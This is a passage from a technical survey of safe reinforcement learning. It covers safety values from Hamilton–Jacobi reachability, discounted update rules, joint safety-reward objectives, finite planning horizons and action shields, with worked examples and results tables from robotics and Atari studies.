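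The guarantee also requires undiscounted costs. With γ_c = 0.99, a single unsafe step at step 500 adds only 0.0066 to the discounted cost, so a policy that is certain to fail at that step would still satisfy a budget of 0.01.

Other limits apply at every step, and Wachi and colleagues distinguish two versions:

- **On the average:** E[c_t] ≤ ξ_t at each step t
- **Without exception:** P(c_t ≤ ξ_t) = 1 at each step t

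A robot with a 1% chance of a collision on each of 100 steps meets a limit of 0.01 on the average number of collisions at each step. If the risks are independent, 63% of its runs include a collision. The second version allows no collisions. The threshold ξ_t can vary, as a speed limit does along a road. It can also express a budget that every run must stay within. If the budget is 5 and the robot has used 3, its threshold for the next step is 2. Wachi and colleagues note that limits without exceptions usually make agents safer but reduce their reward.

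An agent that must obey a limit at every step can't rely only on checking whether its current state is safe. That state may already be irrecoverable, meaning that every course of action from it eventually breaks the limit.

### The safety value

The safety value answers this question with one number per state. The designer gives each state a margin g(s), such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is negative when the state is unsafe. The score of a path is its lowest margin, and the safety value of a state is the best score that any policy can achieve from there:

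V(s) = max over policies of min over t of g(s_t)

Li, Kim and Herbert (2026) explain in *Safe Score Matching* that this is useful because it turns a requirement on every future step into a requirement on the starting state alone. If V(s) is zero or more, some policy can stay safe forever. If g(s) is positive but V(s) is negative, the state is irrecoverable.

Ma and colleagues use the example of emergency braking, with a car that can slow down by at most 5 metres per second every second. Suppose an obstacle is 30 metres ahead, so the margin is 30 whatever the speed. At 15 metres per second, the car needs 22.5 metres to stop, so its safety value is 7.5. At 20 metres per second, it needs 40 metres, so a crash is already unavoidable. Its safety value is −10 if the margin keeps falling past the obstacle.

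The idea comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that treats safety as a game in which a controller maximises the lowest margin and a disturbance, such as wind or a slippery road, minimises it. The disturbance can respond to the controller's current action but not to its future ones. If the disturbance can reduce the car's braking to 3 metres per second every second, the car needs 37.5 metres to stop from 15 metres per second, so its safety value falls from 7.5 to −7.5.

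In continuous time, the safety value solves a partial differential equation, which engineers have traditionally solved on a grid of states. The grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 points for each variable, the braking car needs 10,000 grid points for its distance and speed. The swerving car in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has six variables and would need a trillion. Researchers therefore want to learn the safety value from experience instead.

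### Why learning it needs a discount

The lowest margin on a path is either the current margin or the lowest margin on the rest of the path, whichever is smaller. This gives an update that resembles the Bellman equation:

V(s) = min{g(s), max over a of V(s′)}

Unlike the ordinary Bellman update, the update based on a path's worst moment isn't a contraction, so repeating it doesn't necessarily shrink errors. For a robot that stays parked at a safety margin of 4, the correct value is 4, but every number up to 4 satisfies the update's equation, V = min{4, V}. If the stored estimate is −5, the update will leave it at −5 forever. Starting from high estimates avoids this in a table, but a neural network can produce a low estimate at any point in training.

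Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, credit the usual remedy to work by Fisac and colleagues in 2019. Suppose each step has a probability 1 − γ of being the last. If the run ends now, its lowest margin is g(s). If it continues, the lowest margin is the smaller of g(s) and whatever comes later. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives:

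V(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{g(s), max over a of V(s′)}

The update is now a contraction with factor γ. For the parked robot, the only solution is V = 4. At γ = 0.9, one update moves the estimate from −5 to −4.1, which reduces the error from 9 to 8.1.

Now suppose a robot is in a corridor of five cells. Cell 1 is level, so the robot can stay there. Cells 2 to 4 slope so steeply that the robot slides forward one cell per step, and cell 5 is a drop it can't leave. The margin is the number of cells to the drop, or −1 in the drop itself. At γ = 0.9, working backwards gives:

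- **Cell 4:** 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.80
- **Cell 3:** 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−0.80) = −0.52
- **Cell 2:** 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (−0.52) = −0.17

The last column of the table below shows the discounted sum of costs when a fall has a one-time cost of 1 and nothing else has a cost.

| Cell | Margin | Safety value, no discount | Safety value, γ = 0.9 | Safety value, γ = 0.8 | Discounted cost, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
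| 1 (level) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | −0.17 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | −0.52 | −0.08 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | −0.80 | −0.60 | 0.90 |
| 5 (drop) | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The discounted cost separates the safe cell from the others, since it is 0 only where the robot never falls. But it is lower for cell 2 than for cell 4, although a fall is certain from both, and a budget of 0.75 would accept a start in cell 2. It is also 0 for every safe state, whether the robot has four metres to spare or four millimetres, while the safety value shows how much room is left.

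When a safety violation is unavoidable, a sum of costs has the advantage of accounting for how long it lasts. The undiscounted safety value depends only on the lowest margin along the path, so a path that touches −1 for one step scores worse than one that stays at −0.9 forever. A robot that is certain to enter a danger zone therefore can't improve its score just by leaving sooner.

### Keeping the sign right

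At γ = 0.8, cell 2 has a positive safety value even though the robot will certainly fall. The discounted update gives some weight to the good margins before the accident, and enough of them make the total positive. A higher γ limits this error to states farther from the drop but does not remove it. On a longer, similar slope at γ = 0.99, a robot 14 steps from the drop has a value of 0.14. If it moves ten cells a second, the score classifies it as safe 1.4 seconds before a certain fall.

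In July 2026, El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, presented an update that avoids this error. They discount each margin before taking the minimum, so that a path scores the lowest value of γ^t g(s_t). For avoiding danger, with one decision per step, the update becomes:

V(s) = min{g(s), γ max over a of V(s′)}

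Multiplying a margin by a positive number can't change its sign, so a path scores below zero exactly when it enters an unsafe state. In the corridor at γ = 0.8, cells 2, 3 and 4 now score −0.51, −0.64 and −0.80. El-Hajj and colleagues took this discounting method from 2021 work by Choi and colleagues. They proved that the matching update is a contraction and that its only solution agrees with the continuous-time solution from Hamilton–Jacobi theory.

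The score has the correct sign but loses most of the other information. Over an endless horizon, every safe state scores 0, because even a large margin shrinks towards zero when discounted forever. Cell 1, for example, scores 0 instead of 4. A state long before an inevitable accident scores only slightly below 0. At γ = 0.9, a robot 100 steps from the drop scores about −0.00003, which a neural network with an error of 0.01 could not distinguish from safety. Scoring over a fixed horizon keeps safe states above zero, but the score then leaves out any danger beyond that horizon.

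El-Hajj and colleagues tested the update on two small control problems by training neural networks and comparing them with conventional solutions. In the first, a controller had to push a sliding mass into a target region with a radius of 0.5. A network with two hidden layers of 64 units, trained for 200,000 steps, closely matched the reference values. The mass can reach the target from anywhere given unlimited time, so this problem had no boundary between success and failure to check.

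In the second problem, a car moving at a constant 1 metre per second could only steer, and had to avoid a circular region. The network's boundary between safe states and those from which the car could not avoid the region closely matched the boundary from an undiscounted solution. El-Hajj and colleagues presented both comparisons as plots and did not report the size of the errors. The tests used known dynamics and no disturbance, and the proof of convergence doesn't cover neural networks.

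### Joining safety and reward in one value

An agent that maximises only its safety value will stay in cell 1 forever and deliver nothing. Li and colleagues handle reward by dividing the states into two groups. In states where the learned safety value indicates that the agent can stay safe, the agent maximises expected return using only actions that preserve safety. In the other states, it ignores reward and tries to minimise the worst future violation.

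Rao and colleagues' method, from October 2026, combines the two aims in one action value. Leaving out the disturbance, the update is:

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) min{r, g(s)} + γ min{r + E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)], Q_safe(s, a)}

The agent learns Q_safe, the safety value of its current policy, while it learns the policy itself. It scores each action by its reward or its safety value, whichever is lower, so no amount of reward can make up for a negative safety value. In the full version, an adversary also picks the worst disturbance at each step.

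The ceiling only works as intended if the margins are large compared with the rewards, so the designer multiplies every margin by a constant K. Here are three possible actions, with γ so close to 1 that the first term doesn't matter:

| Action | Reward from now on | Safety value | Joint value, K = 1 | Joint value, K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 50 | −2 | −2 | −20 |
| Brisk | 20 | 3 | 3 | 20 |
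| Timid | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The agent rejects the reckless action at both K = 1 and K = 10. At K = 1, it picks the timid action over the brisk one, giving up 15 points of reward for extra room it doesn't need. At K = 10, the ceiling no longer affects either safe action, so the agent picks the brisk one.

Rao and colleagues proved that a large enough K leads to the highest return that any safe policy can earn. A sufficient value is

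K = (2 − γ) R_max / ((1 − γ) δ)

where R_max is the largest reward for one step and δ is the smallest safety value, before scaling, that the policies in question have anywhere in the safe region. With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and δ = 0.1, K is 1,010. As δ approaches zero, K grows without limit. Rao and colleagues warn that such large values can make training unstable, and advise setting K as high as is practical.

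The proof applies to tables of values and assumes that learning gets close to a safe solution. Each of the two updates is a contraction while the other value stays fixed. The combined update might not be a contraction, because a tiny change in Q can switch the agent to a different action and change its safety value abruptly. The algorithm therefore updates the safety value much faster than the joint value, so that the safety value keeps up with changes in the policy.

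For larger problems, Rao and colleagues built a neural-network version called JointSAC and tested it on 11 simulated tasks. Three involved walking, hopping or balancing, and eight were movement tasks with a speed limit. An adversary disturbed the robot throughout. They compared JointSAC with a safety filter, which overrides dangerous actions, and with three methods based on a cost budget of zero. They trained each method five times and tested it on 1,500 runs per task. The table shows average reward, with average cost in brackets, for four of the tasks. The two Lagrangian methods adjust how heavily they penalize cost.

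| Task | JointSAC | Safety filter | PPO-Lagrangian | SAC-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267 (0.03) | 1,170 (0.00) | 1,074 (0.97) | 755 (0.40) |
| Walker2d | 2,870 (0.00) | 973 (0.00) | 3,963 (0.25) | 701 (0.27) |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit, version 0 | 1,783 (0.00) | 986 (0.01) | 2,214 (152.87) | 2,256 (0.15) |
| Walker2d, speed limit, version 1 | 2,057 (0.02) | 576 (0.21) | 1,178 (1.52) | 433 (0.60) |

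JointSAC's average cost was at most 0.03 on each of the 11 tasks, and it got the highest reward on six. On four of the other five, the method with the highest reward had an average cost between 0.12 and 0.36. On the fifth, a balancing task, JointSAC scored 999 and two other methods scored 1,000, all with zero cost. JointSAC also got more reward than the safety filter on every task except the balancing one. These results suggest that a method can be strictly safe and still get most of the reward, at least on tasks where the designer can state the danger precisely.

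### The designer must supply the margin

In the simulated tasks, danger meant falling over or going too fast, which a program can measure exactly. Jiang and colleagues faced a harder problem with a real car on a slippery road, since swerving hard enough to miss an obstacle can send the car into a skid. They calculated one margin from the positions of the car and the obstacle, treated as rectangles, and another from a model of when the tyres lose their grip. They rescaled both margins and combined them into one number that approximates the worse of the two.

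The safety value was learned from records of more than 300 avoidance manoeuvres by five professional drivers, expanded to about 4.4 million data points, and was then used to calculate the cost in a constrained Markov decision process. In simulation, agents trained this way avoided the obstacle and reached the target beyond it in all ten tests. Agents trained with the current moment's margin also avoided every collision, but reached the target in only seven of ten. Looking ahead therefore helped agents recover after the swerve, although these tests are too few to measure the benefit precisely.

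The team also turned off a real car's electronic stability control and drove it towards an obstacle at about 15 metres per second. Compared with a conventional planner, the learned policy reduced the peak sideways speed from 1.24 to 0.67 metres per second and the peak steering angle from 11.25 to 4.96 degrees. Both methods avoided the obstacle. The published figures come from a single case.

A mistake in the margin affects everything the agent learns from it. If the designer forgets about skidding, an agent that follows the safety value will make swerves that end in a skid. Without discounting, only the sign of the margin affects which states count as safe, but with the older discounted update, its size matters too. On the long slope at γ = 0.99, the first wrongly approved state is 14 steps from the drop if the drop has a margin of −1, and 39 steps away if the margin is −10. Rao and colleagues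 add that margins are often hard to specify in unstructured surroundings, and that their method assumes the agent can observe the full state.

### Neural networks weaken the guarantee

A safety value computed exactly is a guarantee as long as the model and margin are right, but a learned one is an estimate. Li and colleagues showed that the estimate can fail badly in a simulated running task with a speed limit. They trained each method five times and counted the steps above the limit, aiming for an average of at most 25 per run.

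| Method | Type of limit | Average reward | Average unsafe steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAL | Cost budget | 2,631 | 28.3 |
| RAC | Safety value | 5,014 | 391.7 |
| RESPO | Safety value | 2,323 | 8.4 |
| Safe Score Matching | Safety value | 2,754 | 0.0 |

RAC is designed to keep every step safe, but it did far worse than the method designed only to meet a budget on average. Two of RAC's five training runs produced agents that broke the limit at almost every step. Safe Score Matching, Li and colleagues' own method, had almost no unsafe steps, so a learned safety value can work well. The strictness of the stated limit doesn't indicate how safe the trained agent will be.

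Li and colleagues also showed that a bound on the error would make it possible to exclude every doomed state. Suppose the learned value for the braking car is never wrong by more than 2 metres. The only doomed states that could pass as safe are then those that would miss safety by 2 metres or less, and requiring a learned value of at least 2 metres, instead of 0, would exclude these as well. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know when such a bound holds.

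### An average over next states is not a worst case

Li and colleagues' analysis assumes that each action has only one possible result. Rao and colleagues allow random results, and their safety value compares the average over next states with the current margin. Averaging can hide a rare disaster, just as expected return can.

Suppose a robot must cross a ledge. It has a 99% chance of reaching a safe place with a margin of 4 and a 1% chance of falling to a margin of −1. The average is 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = 3.95, so the ledge looks almost perfectly safe even though its worst case is −1. Changing the discount factor γ doesn't solve this problem, and giving the fall a more negative margin has the same weakness as raising the penalty for an accident.

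The error can also build up over time. If the robot stays on a ledge with a margin of 4 and has a 1% chance of falling at every step, it will certainly fall eventually, after 100 steps on average. At γ = 0.99, its safety value is still 1.51. Raising γ to 0.999 does help here, lowering the value to −0.55.

Rao and colleagues' safety theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the learned safety value is clearly negative for every action that could leave the safe region. Jiang and colleagues' method for the car has a related gap between theory and training. The theory takes the worst case over disturbances, but the training rule uses only the recorded next state, so the learned value reflects the disturbances the drivers encountered.

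A designer can restore worst-case evaluation by modeling the slip as a move by the disturbance rather than as a random event. The ledge then scores −1 no matter how unlikely a fall is, so the main drawback of Heger's criterion returns.

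## Finite horizons for checking that an action is safe

A safety value covers everything that may ever happen from a state, which makes it hard to learn and verify. Many designers instead ask whether an action can lead to harm within the next H steps, which an agent can often answer by simulation. The answer is only useful if the dangers that matter appear within those H steps, so the main difficulty is choosing H.

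### Scoring over a fixed number of steps

The finite-horizon return is the sum of the next H rewards, with or without discounting. The agent finds the best expected score by working backwards from the last step. Let Q_k(s, a) be the value of action a in state s when k steps remain. With no steps left there is nothing to earn, so Q_0 is 0 everywhere, and each longer horizon builds on the one before:

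Q_k(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q_(k−1)(s′, a′)

After H rounds the result is exact, even at γ = 1. Replacing the sum over next states with a minimum gives the worst case over H steps.

A similar calculation gives the chance of staying safe. The agent assigns 0 to every unsafe state, and 1 to every safe state when no steps are left. It then works backwards by averaging over next states. If a robot has an unavoidable 1% chance of falling at each step, its chance of staying upright is about 90% over 10 steps but 0.004% over 1,000, so a safety probability is hard to interpret without the number of steps it covers.

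Finite horizons also change how an agent behaves. Suppose a delivery robot has worn brakes, so it has to drive slowly and earns 4 points per step. One step in the workshop earns nothing, but afterwards the robot can drive at full speed and earn 6 points per step. Without discounting, the values are:

| Steps left | Drive on | Visit workshop | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | Drive on |
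| 2 | 8 | 6 | Drive on |
| 3 | 12 | 12 | Tie |
| 4 | 16 | 18 | Visit workshop |
| 5 | 22 | 24 | Visit workshop |

The robot is in the same state in every row, but the best action depends on the time left. A finite-horizon agent therefore needs a separate rule for each number of remaining steps, and near the end it ignores any benefit that would come only after the horizon.

Engineers usually avoid a fixed end by replanning, which is called receding-horizon control or model-predictive control. The agent plans H steps ahead, takes the first action, and then plans H steps ahead again from its new state. It always has H steps left, so its rule no longer depends on the time step, and it uses the same row of the table every time. With H = 4, the robot goes to the workshop at once, but with H = 2 it never goes, even if it runs for years, because two steps are too few to make up for the reward it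 loses by going.

Replanning works better for avoiding dangers. A loss just past the end of one plan falls within the next, so the agent can avoid it unless its earlier actions have already made the loss inevitable.

### How much a short horizon leaves out

If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, the rewards after the first H steps can add at most

γ^H r_max / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, the discounted return is at most 100. A 10-step return can omit up to 90.4 of this, a 100-step return up to 36.6, and a 500-step return up to 0.66. At γ = 0.9, the maximum return is only 10, and a 10-step return omits at most 3.5.

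A 10-step score is therefore a poor approximation to the expected infinite-horizon return at γ = 0.99. One remedy is to add an estimate of the value of the state where the plan ends, multiplied by γ^H. Any remaining error then comes from that estimate. Another remedy is to use the infinite-horizon return to choose between safe actions, and the short horizon only to check for danger. This works if every danger can be detected within the short horizon.

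### Irrecoverable states and the braking car

Thomas, Luo and Ma make that condition precise in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022). The designer lists the unsafe states, such as a collision, but doesn't have to list the irrecoverable ones, which would require knowing how the machine moves. The key assumption is that, for some number H*, every sequence of actions from any irrecoverable state reaches an unsafe state within H* steps. An agent that has a perfect model and looks H* steps ahead can then recognise every irrecoverable state before entering it.

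In Ma and colleagues' braking example, H* depends on the car's speed. The car slows by 5 metres per second every second, so from 20 metres per second it takes 4 seconds and 40 metres to stop. At ten decisions a second, that is 40 steps. If an obstacle is less than 40 metres ahead, the car will crash within those 40 steps even under full braking, and sooner with any other action.

Suppose the car only checks whether it could avoid a crash for the next H steps, and brakes fully when the answer is about to become no. It then behaves roughly as follows:

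| Horizon | Distance at which it brakes | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 17.5 m | 15 m/s |
| 20 steps | 30 m | 10 m/s |
| 30 steps | 37.5 m | 5 m/s |
| 40 steps | 40 m | No impact |

The car crashes with any horizon shorter than 40 steps, though less severely as the horizon gets longer. Replanning ten times a second doesn't prevent the crash, because by the time it comes within the horizon, the car can no longer stop.

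The required horizon changes with the machine and its surroundings. If ice halves the car's braking, H* doubles to 80 steps. If the controller makes 50 decisions a second on a dry road, the same 4 seconds take 200 steps. Some dangers take far longer to appear. A delivery robot that has driven too far to return on its remaining battery may keep going for another hour, or 36,000 steps at ten per second, so looking 40 steps ahead would not reveal the problem.

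### How large a penalty has to be

Thomas and colleagues use H* to calculate a penalty that makes every unsafe action score below every safe one. They assume that each action has a single, certain result. An agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and loses C points at every step from then on. The proof compares the best possible outcome of an unsafe action with the worst possible outcome of a safe one:

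- **Unsafe action:** the agent earns r_max for H* steps and then loses C forever, for a total of [r_max (1 − γ^H\*) − C γ^H\*] / (1 − γ).
- **Safe action:** the agent earns r_min forever, for a total of r_min / (1 − γ).

The safe action always scores higher if

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H\* − r_max

For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the smallest sufficient penalties are:

| H* | Penalty per step, C | Total penalty, C / (1 − γ) |
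|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 10.6 |
| 40 | 0.49 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 1.73 | 173 |
| 500 | 151 | 15,120 |

The penalty C can be small when a violation soon follows an unsafe action, because the violation also ends all future rewards. The required penalty grows exponentially with H*, since the agent collects rewards before the violation and discounts the eventual loss. Underestimating H* therefore removes the guarantee. If a designer assumes H* = 10 and sets C = 0.2, but the true H* is 40, an unsafe action can score up to 19.7, while a safe action might score 0.

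This result is consistent with the earlier finding that no finite penalty rules out the delivery robot's shortcut, because the shortcut only sometimes leads to an accident, whereas an unsafe action in the lemma is certain to lead to one.

In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues outline an extension to random results, but it has a gap. An action counts as safe if some policy can keep the chance of ever failing below p. All other actions must lead to failure within H steps with probability at least q. The formula for the penalty divides by qγ^H − p, which must be positive, but they also note that q can't exceed p, which means qγ^H − p is never positive. The argument can work if every action is either clearly safe or clearly unsafe. For example, if safe actions fail less than 1% of the time and unsafe ones fail at least 50% of the time within ten steps, the formula gives a penalty of about 1.24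 per step at γ = 0.99.

### Imagining the next ten steps

An agent rarely knows exactly how the world will respond. Thomas and colleagues therefore let it predict a set of possible next states, T̂(s, a), and assume the worst of them. They call the resulting update "Bellmin":

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ min max Q(s′, a′)

The update takes the minimum over the predicted next states s′ and the maximum over the agent's next actions a′. In unsafe states, −C replaces the reward. This is a robust decision problem whose uncertainty set contains the model's predictions. The update is a contraction, and if the real next state is always in the predicted set, the resulting values are never too high.

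If C is large enough, no unsafe action can reach a pessimistic value of r_min / (1 − γ). So if at least one action reaches that value, the action with the highest pessimistic value is safe. In unfamiliar states, though, the predicted set may have to be so large that no action reaches that value, and the theorem then doesn't guarantee safety.

The practical algorithm, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization, trains several neural networks to predict the next state. It then uses them to simulate 10 steps from states the robot has visited, choosing one of the networks at random for each step. The policy and the action values are trained on a mixture of 10% real and 90% simulated experience. The action values still estimate an infinite-horizon return, so the 10-step limit applies only to the simulated runs.

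Thomas and colleagues tested the algorithm on four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a running "cheetah", a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. A violation meant falling over or, for the cheetah, touching the ground with its head. They compared the algorithm with the same algorithm without the penalty and with four safety methods that don't learn a model. Over five training runs per method, their algorithm earned rewards similar to or higher than those of the four safety methods, with a fraction of the violations. The version without the penalty learned about as fast but had more violations. Larger fixed penalties reduced violations further and slowed learning.

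Part of the new algorithm's advantage over the other safety methods may come from looking further ahead. After tuning, the other methods' safety critics used discount factors of 0.5 or 0.6, which give an effective horizon of 2 to 2.5 steps. The new algorithm worked slightly better with 10 imagined steps than with 5.

The tested algorithm also differed from the one in the theorem in that it averaged the networks' predictions instead of taking the minimum, because averaging gave better results. Thomas and colleagues suspect that the minimum was too conservative and hindered exploration. The experiments therefore support combining short-term prediction with a penalty, but not the worst-case update that would provide the guarantee. The robots still fell during training, though less often.

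### Shields that look ahead

A penalty affects what the agent learns, whereas a shield checks each action before the agent takes it and substitutes another if the check fails. In classical shielding, engineers write a simplified model of the environment in advance and calculate which actions are safe over any number of steps. Such a model is hard to write for complex environments, so later shields search or simulate a limited number of steps instead.

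Bounded prescience shielding, a 2021 method for Atari video games, runs the game's simulator and in the worst case tries every sequence of actions. With 18 joystick actions, there are 1.9 million sequences of five steps and about 7 billion billion of fifteen. In *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) note that the method needs a lot of computation even with a horizon of five steps (H = 5).

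They also show what such a short search can miss. A robot that looks two squares ahead can avoid a vat of acid next to its path. But it may step onto a conveyor belt that carries it into another vat farther away, because the second vat is beyond its horizon when it steps on.

*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) replaced the simulator with a model that the agent learns from experience. Its shield samples several imagined futures in which the agent follows its own policy, with some random variation, and rejects the proposed action if too many of them contain a violation. The shield looked 2 steps ahead in a grid world and 6 in a driving task. Goodall and Belardinelli give a figure of 15 steps for this method, which matches the length of the imagined runs used to train the policy, not the shield's horizon.

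In the driving task, a car had to get as close as possible to a cliff edge without going over. At each step, its controls could stick and repeat the previous action.

| Chance of sticking | Method | Falls in training | Falls per test run | Test reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No shield | 90.0 | 0 | 10.76 |
| 10% | Learned model | 58.2 | 0 | 8.57 |
| 10% | Simulator search | 24.0 | 0 | 10.50 |
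| 50% | No shield | 157.6 | 0.54 | 6.63 |
| 50% | Learned model | 91.8 | 0.18 | 8.10 |
| 50% | Simulator search | 80.4 | 0.22 | 7.10 |

The learned shield prevented 35% of the training falls at the lower rate of sticking and 42% at the higher rate. In the grid world, which had no randomness, searching the simulator prevented every violation. The learned shield cannot prevent them all because the agent must experience some violations before it can predict them. An untrained shield may also label safe states as unsafe and stop the agent from exploring. He and colleagues therefore left it off for the first 60 driving runs, when the agent had learned the least about the danger.

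Simulating the agent's own policy can give an earlier warning than searching for an escape. In the braking example, if the policy would keep the car moving at 20 metres per second, the simulated car reaches an obstacle 40 metres ahead in only 20 steps. The real car can still stop in time if the shield can switch to a policy that brakes properly.

### Extending the horizon with a safety critic

Goodall and Belardinelli's shield simulates 512 futures of 15 steps each. A safety critic estimates the cost of violations after the fifteenth step, which extends the check to 30 steps without further simulation. The shield accepts an action if at least 99% of the simulated futures appear safe. The target is 90%, and the extra 9 percentage points allow for error. If the action is rejected, a second policy takes over, whose only objective is to avoid violations.

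They trained each method for 10 million steps on five Atari games. The safety rules included not crashing the car in *Enduro* and not running out of oxygen in *Seaquest*.

| Game | Violations, no shield | Violations, shield | Reduction | Best score, no shield | Best score, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | 33% | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| DoubleDunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | 92% | 24 | 24 |
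| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | 21% | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| KungFuMaster | 427,476 | 10,936 | 97% | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | 45% | 4,860 | 145,550 |

Violations fell in every game, and the best score fell only in Enduro, by 2 points. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that safety and reward were well aligned in these games, which would not be true of every task. The results come from one training run per game, so the exact reductions may be partly due to chance.

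The check is also weaker over the extra 15 steps than over the first 15, because it catches violations that are nearly certain but can miss many that are only likely. The critic estimates an average discounted cost, and the shield treats a future as safe if its total cost is below γ^29 times the cost of a violation, which is 75% of that cost at γ = 0.99. An imagined future with no violation in the first 15 steps can therefore pass even if the critic correctly estimates a 70% chance of a violation immediately afterwards.

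### The price of looking further

Each simulated step starts from the predicted result of the previous one, so errors accumulate. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that, to estimate the chance of staying safe for n steps to within ε, it is enough for the model's error at each step to be at most ε/n. This error is the largest difference between the model's probability and the true probability for any set of next states. With ε = 0.09, the allowed error is 1.8% per step over 5 steps, 0.3% over 30 and 0.03% over 300.

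Their bound on the data needed grows with the square of the horizon. In a grid world with five actions and four possible next squares, the bound is about 12 million tries of every action in each square for an error of 0.3% at 95% confidence. A real agent would usually need far fewer because the bound covers the worst case.

Even with a good model, an accurate estimate requires enough simulated futures. If the model were perfect, 512 futures would put the estimate within 9 percentage points of the true value with 99.95% confidence. For a learned model that just meets the error limit, the corresponding theorem gives only 75% confidence.

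Exact calculation avoids sampling but quickly becomes too slow. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023) tested a shield that uses logical rules to calculate the probability that each action is safe. They varied how many steps the rules covered in a version of Pacman with moving fire ghosts. Higher returns and lower violation scores are better.

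| Steps ahead | Size of compiled rules | Evaluation time | Return | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 116 | 0.01 s | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1,073 | 0.08 s | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 8,246 | 0.66 s | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 373,676 | 27.39 s | Not tested | Not tested |

Looking two steps ahead instead of one reduced violations by 21%, and a third step reduced them by another 12%. Adding a fourth step made each evaluation take about 40 times as long. At that speed, computation time limits the horizon to far fewer steps than the agent would need to foresee most traps.

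### Predicting failure without simulation

A neural network can learn to recognise approaching danger from past runs. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (October 2026) used this approach to prevent a simulated four-legged robot from falling. They labelled each moment in a past run as unsafe if the robot fell within the next H steps, and safe otherwise, then trained five networks to predict the label. Unsafe labels are less reliable when the fall is further away, so they gave a label 25 steps before a fall only 28% of the normal weight.

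The shield uses the CVaR of the five predictions with α = 0.4, which is the average of the two most pessimistic. If an action would lower the predicted safety too much, the shield changes it by the smallest amount that should correct the problem. A single formula gives the correction, so the robot doesn't have to search through possible futures while it moves. However, the correction gets weaker as the five networks disagree more, whereas a cautious designer might expect it to get stronger.

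Ju and colleagues trained the robot on flat ground and tested it with random actions, sudden pushes and uneven ground. It succeeded more often with their shield than without one and, in most tests, more often than with a shield that checked only the next step. They also compared horizons of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps. With a horizon of 1 step, the robot tended to fail under strong disturbances. At 50 steps, the shield intervened too much, which reduced rewards and sometimes success. The best compromise was 25 steps, or half a second.

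The new predictor also gave earlier warnings than SafeFall, a predictor that other researchers designed to trigger a protective fall. On flat ground, it detected failures about 30 steps in advance, compared with 12 for SafeFall. On uneven ground, the figures were 25 and 17. Both predictors classified only between 55% and 62% of cases correctly. The horizon used in the comparison is also unclear, because Ju and colleagues recommend 25 steps but list 5 in their table of settings.

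These results fit the theory that a longer horizon eventually does harm, but here the harm came from a harder prediction problem rather than from accumulating simulation errors. With a 50-step horizon, the predictor had to learn whether a robot would fall a second later, which depends on many contacts with the ground that haven't happened yet.

### Ten-second limits on real robots

A finite horizon can also define the safety requirement itself. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, November 2026) limits the probability of any violation during a 10-second run to δ.

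They trained policies in simulation for a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone, then used them on the real robots without further training. The humanoid made 50 decisions a second, or 500 per run, with δ = 0.1. The drone made 100 a second, or 1,000 per run, with δ = 0.05. For walking, the humanoid had to keep its base at least 0.67 metres high, its lean within set limits, and its weight over its feet. Separate policies learned to squat and crawl within height limits. The drone had to fly to changing targets while staying at least 0.1 metres from moving obstacles and the edge of the arena.

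The algorithm calculates an ordinary training update. If that update would break the safety limit, the algorithm replaces it with the nearest one that it estimates will respect the limit. In simulation, the resulting policies had fewer violations than policies from standard training and earned similar rewards. On the real drone, the policy avoided obstacles and stayed inside the arena. Mestres and colleagues don't give a failure rate for the real robots.

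Training on the probability limit itself tended to stall, perhaps because a single yes-or-no result per run gives the agent little to learn from. Mestres and colleagues therefore used the workaround that Wachi and colleagues describe, a limit on the expected number of unsafe steps. This guarantees the probability limit only without discounting, but Mestres and colleagues used a discount factor of γ = 0.99. At these settings, their formula gives an upper bound on the probability of a violation of 3.0 for the humanoid and about 115 for the drone. Both bounds are above 1, so they guarantee nothing. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are loose and that the robots were safer than the theory could show.

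The time limit also affects how much protection the requirement offers. If a humanoid has a 10% chance of a violation in each 10-second run, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one violation is 47% over a minute and 96% over five minutes. Keeping the risk below 1% for an hour would require a δ of about 0.00003 per run. A 10-second limit can suit a short manoeuvre, but a robot that works all day needs a requirement that covers the day.

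### Making every plan end somewhere safe

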